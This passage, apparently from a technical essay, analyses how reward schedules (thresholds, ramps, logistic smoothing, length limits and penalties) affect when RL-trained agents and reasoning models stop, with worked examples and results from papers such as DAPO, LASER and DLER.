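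Scores at these early exits varied widely. Kimi K2.6 averaged only 0.11 when it stopped, while its successor, Kimi K2.7 Code, averaged 0.51. In 14 cases, the agent stopped with a score of 0.75 or more, apparently treating the task as finished. Half of these were on a single task, where seven different models stopped at scores between 0.80 and 0.87 with about 20 minutes remaining. They more likely all missed similar defects than stopped at a threshold, because they couldn't see the grader's tests or their scores and so had no score to aim for.

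### What sales quotas add

For people, there is at least field evidence from incentive contracts. Oyer found, in company-level data over time, that manufacturers sell more at the end of their fiscal year and less at the start. Companies end their fiscal years in different months, which helps to separate the effect of the fiscal calendar from seasonal effects such as Christmas. One would expect this pattern if many salespeople work towards annual targets.

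The sales figures support the general idea that people respond to jumps in pay, but they are weaker evidence of when an agent will quit, because salespeople can move orders into the next period, which an agent usually can't do. They also don't show how often a trained model would abandon useful work.

### A test for threshold effects

Economists who study taxes look for threshold effects by plotting how many people earn each amount and checking for *bunching*, an unusually large number of people at the point where the tax schedule changes. The same method would work for trained agents, using a plot of how many episodes end at each level of progress.

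In 1,000 episodes of the 20-unit job with its bonus at the tenth unit, an agent might stop after each of 8, 9, 11 and 12 units about 40 times, but after ten units 300 times. Based on the neighbouring points, one would expect about 40 stops at ten, so the excess is about 260. The experimenter then retrains the agent with the bonus at the fourteenth unit. If the excess moves to fourteen, the bonus is causing it, but if it stays at ten, the cause is something else, such as a natural break in the task.

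An excess of episodes ending at the threshold doesn't by itself prove that agents are stopping prematurely, because a bonus at ten units also leads agents that would have stopped at six to do more work. To count the episodes that the bonus cuts short, the experimenter needs a second group of agents that earns the same 30 points spread evenly over all 20 units. If 500 of that group's 1,000 episodes continue past ten units, and only 200 of 1,000 do under the bonus, the bonus has cut about 300 short.

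A trained policy with little randomness may end every episode at the same point, leaving no neighbouring points to compare. Varying the step penalty between episodes would spread out the stopping points. The experimenter must also plot terminations and truncations separately, or a turn limit at ten units would look like the agent's decision to stop there.

The kernel results are enough for a crude version of the plot. Liu, Xu and colleagues measured these shares of all generated kernels on the second level of KernelBench. The last column gives the proportion of kernels at 1× or better that fell short of 1.2×.

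| Model | At least 1× | At least 1.2× | Short of 1.2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 30.6% | 9.2% | 70% |
| Dr. Kernel 8B before reinforcement learning | 8.8% | 5.6% | 36% |
| Dr. Kernel 8B | 46.0% | 20.0% | 57% |
| Dr. Kernel 14B | 49.2% | 25.6% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 46.7% | 28.6% | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50.0% | 26.7% | 47% |

AutoTriton, which was trained without a reward for speed, has the largest proportion of kernels just above 1×, as the theory predicts. Reinforcement learning also raised this proportion for Dr. Kernel 8B, even with the remedies in place. But GPT-5 and Claude, which Liu and colleagues did not train, also have many kernels in this range. Replacing a trivial operation barely changes the running time, so a model that achieves very little will produce kernels near 1× under any reward. The published shares also start at 1×, so we can't tell from them whether more kernels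 are just above that speed than just below it.

Liu and colleagues also measured kernels against a faster reference, the PyTorch program compiled with PyTorch's own compiler. Against this reference, 23.5% of Dr. Kernel 14B's kernels reached 1× and only 1.9% reached 1.2×. About 92% of the kernels that reached 1× were therefore clustered between 1× and 1.2×, although nobody had retrained the model against the faster reference. A faster reference leaves less room for improvement, which alone can produce such a cluster. A stronger test would retrain the model with the correctness bonus given only at 1.3× or faster, and check whether the kernels then cluster at 1.3×.

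## Does a gradual reward schedule remove the incentive to stop?

The usual advice for an agent that stops at a reward threshold is to replace the jump in reward with a gradual rise. This works only if each further step, up to the designer's goal, adds more reward than the step penalty subtracts. If the added reward falls below the penalty before the goal, the agent still stops early, but at a different point. If it is below the penalty throughout, the agent has no reason to start.

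### Slope and step cost

If an agent earns a total reward of R(k) for k units of work, and each unit has a step cost of c, the agent does best to stop at the k that maximizes R(k) − ck. When each unit adds less reward than the one before, that means stopping after the last unit that adds more than c.

In the 20-unit job, the agent loses 1 point for each unit it completes, each unit is worth 2 points to the designer, and the agent earns a 30-point bonus for completing the tenth unit. The table shows five ways of giving the same 30 points. The last column shows how many units the agent completes if it knows that a turn cap will end the job after eight units.

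| How the agent earns 30 points | Units completed | Return | Units completed under a cap of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 at the tenth unit | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 per unit for the first ten units | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| 1.5 per unit for all 20 units | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 for every second unit | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| All 30 at the twentieth unit | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The ramp of 3 points per unit has no jump, but the agent still stops at ten units because the eleventh subtracts 1 point and adds none. Spreading the points over all 20 units gives each one a net gain of 0.5 points, so the agent finishes the job.

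Finishing earns 10 points under every schedule in the table. Under the first two, the agent can earn 20 points by stopping at ten. Under the other three, stopping early always earns less than finishing.

Jumps in the reward schedule therefore don't always make the agent stop early. If every second unit earns 3 points and each unit costs 1, the agent works through the unrewarded units because each pair costs 2 points and earns 3. For the agent to continue, the average slope of the cumulative reward R from its position to some later point has to exceed the step cost c. The agent will finish from any position if R(20) − R(k) is greater than c(20 − k) for every k below 20.

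When the turn cap puts the milestone out of reach, the agent does no work for a single large bonus but completes all eight units under a gradual schedule. A designer who doesn't know how far an agent will get therefore has good reason to reward partial progress, even if a bonus at the end would be enough for an agent that is sure to finish.

The step cost includes risk, which can grow under a gradual schedule because the agent has more to lose as it earns more. Suppose the agent gets 1.5 points per unit, but each unit carries a 2% chance of an accident that ends the job and cancels all its reward. The expected gain from unit n is then 0.5 − 0.03n, which turns negative at the seventeenth unit, so the agent stops at 16. This is premature even if the accident also destroys the work, because the designer's expected gain from unit n is then 1 − 0.04n, which is still positive at the twentieth unit.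 A similar problem arose in *Dr. Kernel*, where the reward rose steadily with a program's speed but too slowly to justify the risk of breaking a correct program.

### Smoothing the jump

Designers often keep the threshold and round off its corners. A common choice is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at x = 0. In the 20-unit job, the reward after k units could be

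R(k) = 30 / (1 + e^(−(k − 10)/w)),

where w sets the width of the rise. A very small w gives almost the original jump at ten units, and a larger w gives a gentler slope.

| Width w | Reward for no work | Largest marginal reward | Agent stops at | Return there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 13 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 15 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 17 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 16 | 5.9 |
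| 7 | 5.8 | 1.07 | 0 | 5.8 |

Moderate smoothing helps. At a width of 4, the agent does 17 units instead of 10 because the upper part of the curve still rises by more than 1 point per unit up to the 17th. However, none of these curves gets the agent to 20 units, and widening the curve further makes the result worse.

At a width of 7, the agent does nothing. The curve is now so flat that only the seventh to fourteenth units raise the agent's net score, by just 0.35 points in total, while the first six would lower it by about 1 point. An agent that had already completed those six units would continue to the fourteenth.

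If the curve is moderately wide, a larger bonus can remove the incentive to stop early. With w at 4, the twentieth unit becomes worthwhile once the total bonus exceeds about 51 points. A straight line needs a total of only slightly more than 20 because it spreads the bonus evenly over the 20 units. With the original jump at ten, no bonus is large enough to make the twentieth unit worthwhile.

### What grading changes in training

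One might expect a jump to cause trouble in training because a learning algorithm can't follow a slope that isn't there. Policy-gradient methods don't need the slope of the reward function, though. They use

gradient of expected return = E[R × ∇ log π],

where R is the return of a sampled episode, π is the probability that the policy assigns to its actions, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to make those actions more probable. The reward enters the formula only as a number. The algorithm needs to know that an episode earned 30 points, but not how the designer calculated them.

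The expected return can change smoothly with the agent's behavior even if the reward jumps. Suppose an agent gets a bonus of 30 for reaching the tenth unit and, before training, continues with the same probability p before each unit. It reaches the tenth unit with probability p¹⁰, so its expected bonus is 30p¹⁰, which changes smoothly with p.

However, the agent may rarely receive the bonus. At p = 0.5, it reaches the tenth unit in about one episode in 1,000. In nearly every batch, the episodes' returns differ only because of step costs, so the shortest episodes have the highest returns and training makes stopping more likely. With this simple policy, an agent that starts with p below about 0.69 learns to stop immediately, even with exact gradients. With the ramp of 3 points per unit, each of the first ten units adds a net 2 points, so training makes continuing more likely even from p = 0.5.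 The jump and the ramp have the same best stopping point, but only the ramp trains an agent that tends to stop early to continue towards that point.

In GRPO, the same problem appears when every answer in a group gets the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero and the group has no effect on the update. If only right answers earn reward and each answer has a 5% chance of being right, a group of five contains no right answer 77% of the time. With a 20% chance, this falls to 33%. Partial credit lets the algorithm rank wrong answers against each other, so fewer groups have no effect. Larger groups would also help, since 16 answers with a 5% chance each are all wrong only 44% of the time.

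Graded rewards also have a drawback, because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Four answers with scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as if they had scored 0, 1, 2 and 3. If tiny differences in score are mostly noise, the model still learns from them as strongly as from real differences.

### The case for linear pay

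*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, by Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom (1987), presents a well-known economic argument for linear pay. In their model, a worker controls the average rate of output over a fixed period, but random noise also affects the total. The worker can see the running total and adjust her effort at any moment. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the employer's best contract pays a fixed sum plus a constant share of final output.

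With a target, the worker's incentive rises and falls depending on the running total, as it did for Holmstrom's salesperson. In the model, an hour of effort is worth the same to the employer whatever the total, so the employer gains nothing from these swings. Pay that rises in a straight line with the total keeps the incentive constant.

The proof depends on the assumptions that the worker's aversion to risk doesn't change with her wealth, that her effort has a cost equivalent to a sum of money, that effort changes only the average rate of output, and that pay has no upper or lower limit. Cetemen and colleagues instead assume capped pay and output that the worker can't see when they argue for a threshold.

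In a standard version of the linear model, effort a costs the worker ka²/2, noise has variance σ², and r measures her aversion to risk. The best share of each extra unit's value to give her is then 1/(1 + rkσ²), which is half when rkσ² is 1. A share below the full value protects her from bad luck but reduces her effort.

A reinforcement learning agent usually maximizes its expected return, so r is zero and the formula gives it the full value of its output, which is 2 points per unit in the 20-unit job. The agent then gains as much from each unit as the designer does, so it stops where the designer would want it to. The total reward rises from 30 to 40 points, but points cost the designer nothing, whereas an employer would have to pay the increase in money.

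The economic model leaves out the decision to quit, because the worker stays for the whole period and chooses only how hard to work. In the 20-unit job, the agent can leave at any time and the step penalty is constant, so a linear reward schedule leads it to do either the whole job or none of it. It completes all 20 units at 1.1 points per unit and none at 0.9.

### Experiments in which the timing changed

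Three experiments compared reward schedules and recorded how long runs lasted or how many steps they took. None tested whether smoothing a threshold prevents early stopping. The experiment with search agents came closest, but the main problem there was that agents failed to stop.

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a language model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A run ended when the model gave an answer or closed its response, or when it hit a cap of ten turns or 8,192 tokens. They used GRPO with groups of five and compared three rewards, with three training runs for each:

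- Exact match gives 1 point if the answer is the same as a reference answer, and 0 otherwise.
- Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "Leiden University Library", the answer "Leiden University" earns 0.8.
- Token F1 with a format term works in the same way, but a well-formed answer with no words in common with the reference earns 0.1 instead of 0.

In later tests on questions that required several linked facts, agents trained on exact match aborted 22.8% of their runs, meaning they failed to finish with an answer. Agents stopped properly more often with token F1, which had an abort rate of 12.7%, and with the format term added, which had a rate of 5.0%.

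The rewards plausibly explain this. Under exact match, a wrong answer and an unfinished run both earn 0, so a model that is unlikely to be right gains little by finishing. Under token F1, the model can earn partial credit for answering, and the format term guarantees at least 0.1 for any well-formed answer. If one answer in a group of five earns 0.1 and the other four runs earn 0, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +2, the same as if it had earned 1.

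The graded rewards also led the agents to search less. In the longest set of training runs, the agent rewarded with plain token F1 went from 6.6 searches per question to 3.4, while the one rewarded with exact match ended at 6.2, close to where it began. Searching less wasn't necessarily better, since in seven of the nine training runs, the versions of the model that searched more tended to score higher. Jayadas and colleagues didn't make the agents keep searching after they chose to answer, so it isn't clear whether some of the shorter searches ended too soon.

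Accuracy was also higher with the graded rewards. After at most 180 training steps, the average share of exactly correct answers across seven benchmarks had risen from 9.2% to 27.1% with exact match, 30.5% with token F1 and 30.7% with the format term. Exact match came last in all three sets of runs. If the reward made no difference, a reward chosen in advance would have a 1 in 27 chance of coming last all three times. One of the exact-match runs later recovered to 31.8%, so this reward may just take longer to work.

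Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact match gave every answer the same reward in too many groups, but they didn't record how much rewards varied within groups. Early in training, fewer than 5% of answers were exact matches, so by the calculation above the model would have learned nothing from nearly four in five groups. Results for larger models conflict. *R1-Searcher* found that token F1 worked better for a model with 7 billion parameters, but a study of deep-research agents with at least 3 billion parameters found that exact match worked better, because the models trained on token F1 stopped giving answers.

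The second experiment, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, varied how quickly the reward shrank with each failed attempt. A 3-billion-parameter model had several turns to solve a maths problem, and a wrong answer brought only a request to try again. The reward for a correct answer depended on the turn:

| Schedule | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
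|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear decay | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Exponential decay | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

All three schedules had similar success rates, but exponential decay reduced the average number of actions by about 10%. This fits the incentives, since solving the problem on the second turn instead of the first loses half the reward under exponential decay, a fifth under linear decay and nothing under the constant schedule. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model reasoned more carefully before answering.

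The model couldn't give up, however, because an episode ended only with a correct answer or at the turn limit. So the number of actions fell because the model succeeded sooner, and the experiment can't show whether a shrinking reward would make an agent quit a problem it might still solve. Also, none of the schedules had a jump before the turn limit.

The third experiment comes from statistics. In *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing*, Taga, Oymak and Shekhar (2026) trained an agent to test a hypothesis about the average of a stream of data by a deadline, such as 100 observations. The agent bets against the hypothesis, starting with 1 imaginary dollar and choosing how much to stake before each observation. If its wealth reaches 20 dollars, the test rejects the hypothesis and the episode ends.

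The basic reward was 1 for rejecting the hypothesis at any time before the deadline and 0 otherwise. Two alternatives also rewarded speed. The "early bonus" reward was 1 + (1 − t/N) and the "urgency" reward was 1 − t/N, where t is the number of observations used and N is the deadline. The basic reward produced the highest chance of rejecting by the deadline. The urgency reward led to earlier rejections but fewer of them overall, and the early bonus fell in between.

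Suppose a cautious strategy always succeeds at observation 90, while a bold one either succeeds at observation 50 or fails. Under the basic reward, the bold strategy is never better. Under the early bonus, a success earns 1.5 at observation 50 and 1.1 at observation 90, so the bold strategy is better if it succeeds more than 73% of the time. Under the urgency reward, the same successes earn 0.5 and 0.1, so the bold strategy breaks even at a 20% success rate. Both speed rewards fall by the same amount per observation, but the urgency reward is close to zero for a late success.

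This experiment measures when episodes end, but the agent has no stop action and influences the timing only through its bets. The trained policy adapted to the threshold, usually making small bets when it was ahead of schedule and staking the maximum when it was behind or the deadline was near. Larger bets can make sense in those situations. In an example from Taga and colleagues, an agent has 20 observations left and still has only its original dollar. The bet that maximizes long-run growth would reach the threshold less than 0.1% of the time, while a bet nearly four times as large would reach it 13% of the time.

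### Experiments on accuracy and learning speed

Other comparisons show whether graded rewards help a model learn, which is a separate question from when it stops. *SSL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared binary, continuous and tiered rewards for training models to operate graphical interfaces and solve grid puzzles.

For the puzzles, the tiered reward divides the grid into nine blocks. A block scores 1 if seven to nine of its cells are right, two thirds if four to six are right, and one third if fewer are. The system averages these scores, assigns the result to a tier, and adds a bonus of up to 0.2 points to the 1 point for a fully correct solution. The continuous reward counts correct cells across the whole grid. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each model solved. Maze is a path-finding task, and ARC-1 and ARC-2 are two sets of visual pattern puzzles.

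| Task | Model size | Binary | Continuous | Tiered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 3 billion | 15.5 | 17.3 | 31.0 |
| Maze | 3 billion | 55.8 | 62.3 | 72.5 |
| ARC-1 | 3 billion | 28.3 | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| ARC-2 | 3 billion | 14.9 | 17.9 | 20.3 |
| Sudoku | 7 billion | 44.7 | 45.0 | 45.4 |
| Maze | 7 billion | 85.7 | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| ARC-1 | 7 billion | 52.8 | 53.7 | 58.2 |
| ARC-2 | 7 billion | 39.0 | 38.4 | 40.3 |

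The tiered reward did best in every row, although its lead was small for the larger model on most tasks. The number of tiers also affected results on the interface tasks. On short tasks, the smaller model averaged 77.3% with two tiers, 82.4% with four and 80.5% with eight.

Wu and colleagues argue that tiers filter out small score differences that have little to do with the quality of a solution. This fits the way GRPO magnifies such differences. But the continuous and tiered rewards for the puzzles also measure partial success differently, so the tiers alone may not explain the gap.

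The tiered reward still contains a large jump. A Sudoku with seven correct digits in every block has 18 wrong cells but earns all the partial credit. Correcting only some of those cells adds nothing, because the remaining point requires a perfect grid. An agent that filled in the grid one cell at a time and received a penalty for each step could have a reason to stop there. Wu and colleagues report only accuracy and the amount of training data needed, so we can't tell from their results whether any agent stopped early.

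A continuous reward did worse than a hard one in Sahoo (2025), *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained for 200 steps on school maths problems and then tested on 100 problems. It solved 40 after training with the hard reward, which was given for correct answers, with a small bonus for format. It solved 28 after training with the continuous reward, and 33 with each of two hybrid schedules that shifted gradually from one reward to the other.

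The continuous reward had two weaknesses that a better design could avoid. It mixed correctness with other measures, such as how predictable the text was and whether it contained words that suggest step-by-step reasoning. It also gave generous credit for near misses. If the right answer is 100, an answer of 90 earns at least 90% of the credit on each of the three measures of numerical correctness. The model therefore gains little from an exact answer, even though an answer that is 10% off may come from completely wrong reasoning.

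The result is also uncertain, because Sahoo trained each version once and a difference of 12 problems in 100 could be due to chance. It shows only accuracy on a small test, not how long the model worked before answering.

*Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams*, the particle-beam study at CERN, reports faster learning with its stepped reward than with continuous ones, but only in a single sentence without figures. The engineers chose the number, positions and values of the steps by trial and error, which may have given the stepped version an advantage.

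That stepped reward still gives the agent an incentive to move towards the target. The penalty stays the same within a band, but each adjustment incurs a larger penalty in an outer band. Over 50 test episodes in simulation, the final agent that adjusted the timing of the accelerating fields needed only 3.6 adjustments on average, and the one that adjusted their voltage needed only 1.6. Both reached the target every time.

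## What do hard and gradual length limits do to language models?

The most studied abrupt drop in reward in language-model training comes from a length limit. The training system stops the model after a fixed number of tokens, say 4,000. An unfinished answer contains no final result, so the grader marks it wrong even if the reasoning was sound.

Reaching the length limit truncates the episode, but the grader scores it as a termination with a failing answer. GRPO doesn't estimate the reward the model would have received by continuing, so its users have looked for other remedies. They can leave unfinished answers out of training, add a penalty that grows with length, or interrupt the model and make it answer immediately.

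### What a hard limit teaches

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, with a limit of 4,000 tokens. After 3,400 tokens it has an answer with a 60% chance of being right. It could check its work, but the check has a 20% chance of running over the limit. Checking is worthwhile only if the model's answer is right more than 75% of the time when the check finishes within the limit, because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If there were no risk of running over, any improvement on 60% would be enough.

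With this limit, a correct answer earns the same reward at 500 tokens as at 3,500. The best policy would therefore shorten only answers that might exceed the limit, but trained models shorten nearly all of their answers.

In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition maths under three different length limits. They tested it on four sets of problems. The original model averaged nearly 16,000 tokens per answer on the hardest set, AIME 2024, which comes from an American maths competition.

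| Limit in training | Average tokens, all four sets | Accuracy, all four sets | Average tokens, AIME | Accuracy, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10,177 | 56.9% | 15,956 | 28.9% |
| 8,192 | 2,915 | 55.3% | 4,465 | 24.8% |
| 6,144 | 2,009 | 52.3% | 2,821 | 20.2% |
| 4,096 | 1,646 | 49.4% | 2,481 | 19.2% |

These runs come close to the retraining test for threshold effects. The answers got shorter as the limit tightened, but on average they ended at 33% to 40% of the limit rather than gathering just below it.

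Accuracy fell, so some of these stops were probably premature. It fell most on AIME, where more than 75% of the original model's answers exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH500, an easier set. But the training may also have made the model reason worse at any length.

### Filtering and softening the limit

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DAPO* that penalising unfinished answers adds noise to the reward, because it punishes good reasoning for being long. They tried two remedies while training a 32-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

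The first, overlong filtering, leaves unfinished answers out of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Training became steadier and accuracy rose. In theory, though, a model that is likely to be wrong does better by never finishing, because a wrong answer inside the limit gets a negative advantage while an unfinished one has no effect.

The second remedy, soft overlong punishment, is a ramp that starts before the limit. For an answer of length L, the system adds this penalty to the reward:

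- 0 if L is at most 16,384 tokens
- (16,384 − L) / 4,096 if L is between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens
- −1 if L is greater than 20,480 tokens

The model can write at most 20,480 tokens. For an answer at three different lengths, the rewards are:

| Length in tokens | Length penalty | Total if right | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

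The gradual penalty doesn't remove the sudden drop in reward at the length limit. A correct answer that just fits earns 0. If it needed a few more tokens, it would be cut off before giving a result, and counting it as wrong would give it −2. This 2-point drop is as large as the drop from 1 to −1 without the gradual penalty.

The ramp changes when a model should stop before the limit. A right answer is worth 2 points more than a wrong one, and 1,000 more tokens inside the ramp lower the reward by 0.24 points, so they are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of being right by more than 12 percentage points. Below 16,384 tokens, where the ramp begins, any improvement is enough. A model whose answer is improving slowly should therefore stop at the start of the ramp, which is another instance of the slope-against-cost condition.

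Yu and colleagues report how accuracy on AIME 2024 grew as they added one technique after another:

| Training method | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Basic GRPO | 30% |
| + overlong filtering | 36% |
| + higher cap on probability increases | 38% |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

Filtering added 6 points of accuracy and the ramp added 3, though each gain might have been different if the techniques had been added in a different order. The table reports only accuracy, so it can't show whether either technique changed where the model stopped.

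### Budgets, bonuses and rivalry within a group

Other designs change the limit or replace it with a reward based on length. Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe several of these designs in a common notation. ThinkPrune keeps the hard limit but tightens it over three stages of training, which should waste fewer attempts than a tight limit from the start. Even the 8,192-token limit in Liu, Zhou and colleagues' experiment cut off more than 45% of training answers at first and still cut off over 10% after 200 steps.

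Length controlled policy optimization (LCPO) gives the model a token budget B with each problem. One version asks for an exact length, and its reward is

R − α|L − B|,

where R is the reward for correctness and α sets the strength of the penalty. With an invented α of 0.0005 and a budget of 2,000 tokens, a right answer earns 0.7 at 1,400 tokens, 1 at 2,000 and 0.7 at 2,600. This discourages stopping early, but it does so even when the model has finished its work.

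The other version treats the budget as a maximum. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right one earns

α(B − L) + δ, kept between 0 and 1,

where δ is the reward for a right answer exactly on budget. (The table in the LASER paper prints B and L the other way round, which would reward longer answers and is presumably a slip.) Each token saved adds to the reward until it reaches 1, so the best place to stop can be well short of the budget. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained a model this way with a maximum of 4,096, its answers averaged only 1,245 tokens and its accuracy was 51.4%, compared with 56.9% for the original model.

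LASER treats a hard length limit as a sudden drop in reward and makes the drop smaller. A right answer gets 1 point at any length, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it stays within a target length. A wrong answer gets −0.5. The model can write up to 16,384 tokens, so few answers are cut off.

The reward still drops abruptly at the target, but continuing past it can raise the expected reward. Suppose the model has reached the target with a 60% chance of being right. Stopping there gives an expected reward of 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 points. Continuing gives more if it raises the chance above 80%. If the chance is already above 75% at the target, stopping is better even if continuing would guarantee a right answer, because the model would lose the bonus.

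With a target of 4,096 tokens, LASER reached 58.7% accuracy, against 49.4% for a hard limit of 4,096. Part of this lead comes from longer answers, since LASER's averaged 5,915 tokens on AIME and many exceeded the target. Comparing runs with similar average lengths is fairer, and it shrinks the gap to 1.8 points. LASER with a target of 2,048 scored 57.1% with an average of 2,895 tokens, while the hard limit of 8,192 scored 55.3% with an average of 2,915.

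A variant called LASER-D sets separate targets for easy, medium and hard problems. Periodically during training, it picks the shortest target at which the model should still produce at least one complete, correct answer among its attempts. It reached 60.3% with 3,520 tokens.

Some designs have no target at all and reward an answer for being shorter than others in its group. One of them, called Efficient Reasoning, gives a right answer

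1 − α / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where z is the answer's distance from the group's average length, in standard deviations. At an α of 0.05, a right answer two standard deviations shorter than average earns 0.994 and one two standard deviations longer earns 0.956. That seems too small a difference to matter, but on MATH500 the model's answers shrank from 5,042 tokens to 1,193 and its accuracy fell from 83.9% to 74.4%. An α eight times as large gave nearly the same result, 1,069 tokens and 74.6%.

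α probably mattered so little because GRPO magnifies small reward differences. When every answer in a group is right, as often happens on easy problems, only length separates their rewards. On AIME, where the model is often wrong, its accuracy at an α of 0.05 was 30.2%, slightly above the original 28.9%. A hard limit, by contrast, does the most harm on hard problems, because it gives no reward for shortening an answer that already fits. Liu, Zhou and colleagues saw training accuracy fall at first under the group-based reward while total reward rose.

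### Interrupting the model

A training system can also interrupt the model before it reaches the limit. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) interrupt the model's reasoning with a sentence announcing that time is up, followed by the marker that ends the reasoning. The model then has up to 2,048 tokens to write its answer. They interrupt at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens so that the model learns to cope with different lengths.

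In the earlier example, a model with a 60% chance of being right was less likely to check its work because running over the limit would forfeit the whole reward. With interruptions, it loses little by starting the check, because it can still give the answer it had if time runs out. It doesn't need to leave a margin, but it also has no incentive to be brief.

Khatri and colleagues compared interruption with a length penalty in an 8-billion-parameter model, using 16,000 hours of processor time per run. They used DAPO's ramp as the penalty but applied it only to correct answers. The penalty began at 12,000 tokens and reached −1 at 14,000, which lowered a correct answer's reward from 1 to 0, still above the −1 for a wrong answer. Replacing interruption with this penalty did not improve results.

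Each run's score was its share of correct answers on 1,000 held-out maths problems. A curve fitted to each run's scores gave an estimate of the ceiling it was approaching. The ceilings for the two methods were within 0.02 of each other, which is about how much repeated runs of a single method differed. This compares only accuracy, so one model could still have stopped much earlier than the other.

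Increasing the limit on each response from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 raised the estimated performance ceiling from 61% to 64.5%, so some of the reasoning that the shorter limit cut off was probably useful. The longer limit also slowed training, and the model needed more than four times as much computation to make half of its eventual gain.

Unfinished answers can also damage training. In the smaller-batch runs, when 10–15% of answers ran over the limit, performance typically fell and didn't recover without intervention. In the final recipe, which used interruptions, the share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. The recipe differed in other ways too, so interruptions may not be the only reason fewer answers ran over.

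### Does the shape of the penalty matter?

LASER's results suggest that a hard limit is a poor design. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that the limit is fine and that earlier researchers trained with it badly. They gave zero reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens and changed three parts of the training algorithm:

- They divided advantages by the standard deviation across the whole batch instead of within each group.
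- They let the algorithm raise the probability of rare tokens faster.
- They discarded problems on which all 16 answers earned the same reward and drew new ones until the batch was full. This is the dynamic sampling in DAPO's table.

Both teams trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same problems with almost the same hard limit, but their results suggest opposite conclusions.

| Model | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens | OlympiadBench accuracy | OlympiadBench tokens |
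|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, tested by the LASER team | 28.9% | 15,956 | 43.3% | 11,510 |
| GRPO with a limit of 4,096 | 19.2% | 2,481 | 38.5% | 1,564 |
| Original, tested by the DLER team | 29.8% | 16,916 | 44.1% | 11,620 |
| DLER with a limit of 4,000 | 34.4% | 3,551 | 48.3% | 2,563 |

The DLER model used far more of its allowance on AIME, and it became more accurate than the original while writing about a fifth as much. Most of the tokens it no longer wrote therefore can't have been useful, and stopping sooner wasn't premature in general.

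The two teams' methods differed in other details, so their results are only roughly comparable. Liu, Dong and colleagues also ran more controlled tests on a model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on AIME kept falling during training with the group-based division of plain GRPO, but with the batch-wide division it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about 3 points higher at a similar length.

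Dynamic sampling had the clearest effect on stopping. Without it, the average answer in training settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit, whereas with it, answers shortened quickly at first and then grew again to use more of the allowed length. Both runs used the same reward, so the reward schedule alone doesn't determine where a trained model stops.

They attribute the early stops to the easy problems. At the start, nearly half of the problems produced 16 answers with zero reward, mostly because all 16 were too long. Later, close to 40% produced 16 right answers, most of them short, and the model adapted to these. This explanation is incomplete, because when all the answers to a problem get the same reward, their advantages are zero before the batch-wide step, so it's unclear how easy problems would shorten answers.

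To test different penalty shapes, they combined their training method with LASER's bonus, with the maximum-budget version of LCPO and with a penalty that follows a cosine curve. Compared with the hard limit, each alternative gave either shorter but less accurate answers or more accurate but longer ones. The hard limit also took the least compute to train with, because the model generates nothing beyond it.

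The LASER team reports that a version of its model with a target of 4,096 tokens scored 35.0% on AIME using 5,789 tokens. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested what appears to be the same model and got 30.6% with 8,194 tokens, so test settings alone may shift results by several points. When they applied their own method to a stronger model with 8 billion parameters and a limit of 6,000 tokens, its AIME score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%, although its scores on three of the other four benchmarks rose slightly. They suspect that the public training problems were too easy for it. The limit may also have been too short for hard problems, since the model had averaged 9,899 tokens on AIME before training.

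They recovered the loss by scaling down part of the trained model's changes and adding it to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% on AIME with an average of 5,013 tokens, up from 3,867 before merging. These results are consistent with either explanation.

### How the algorithm itself favours shorter or longer answers

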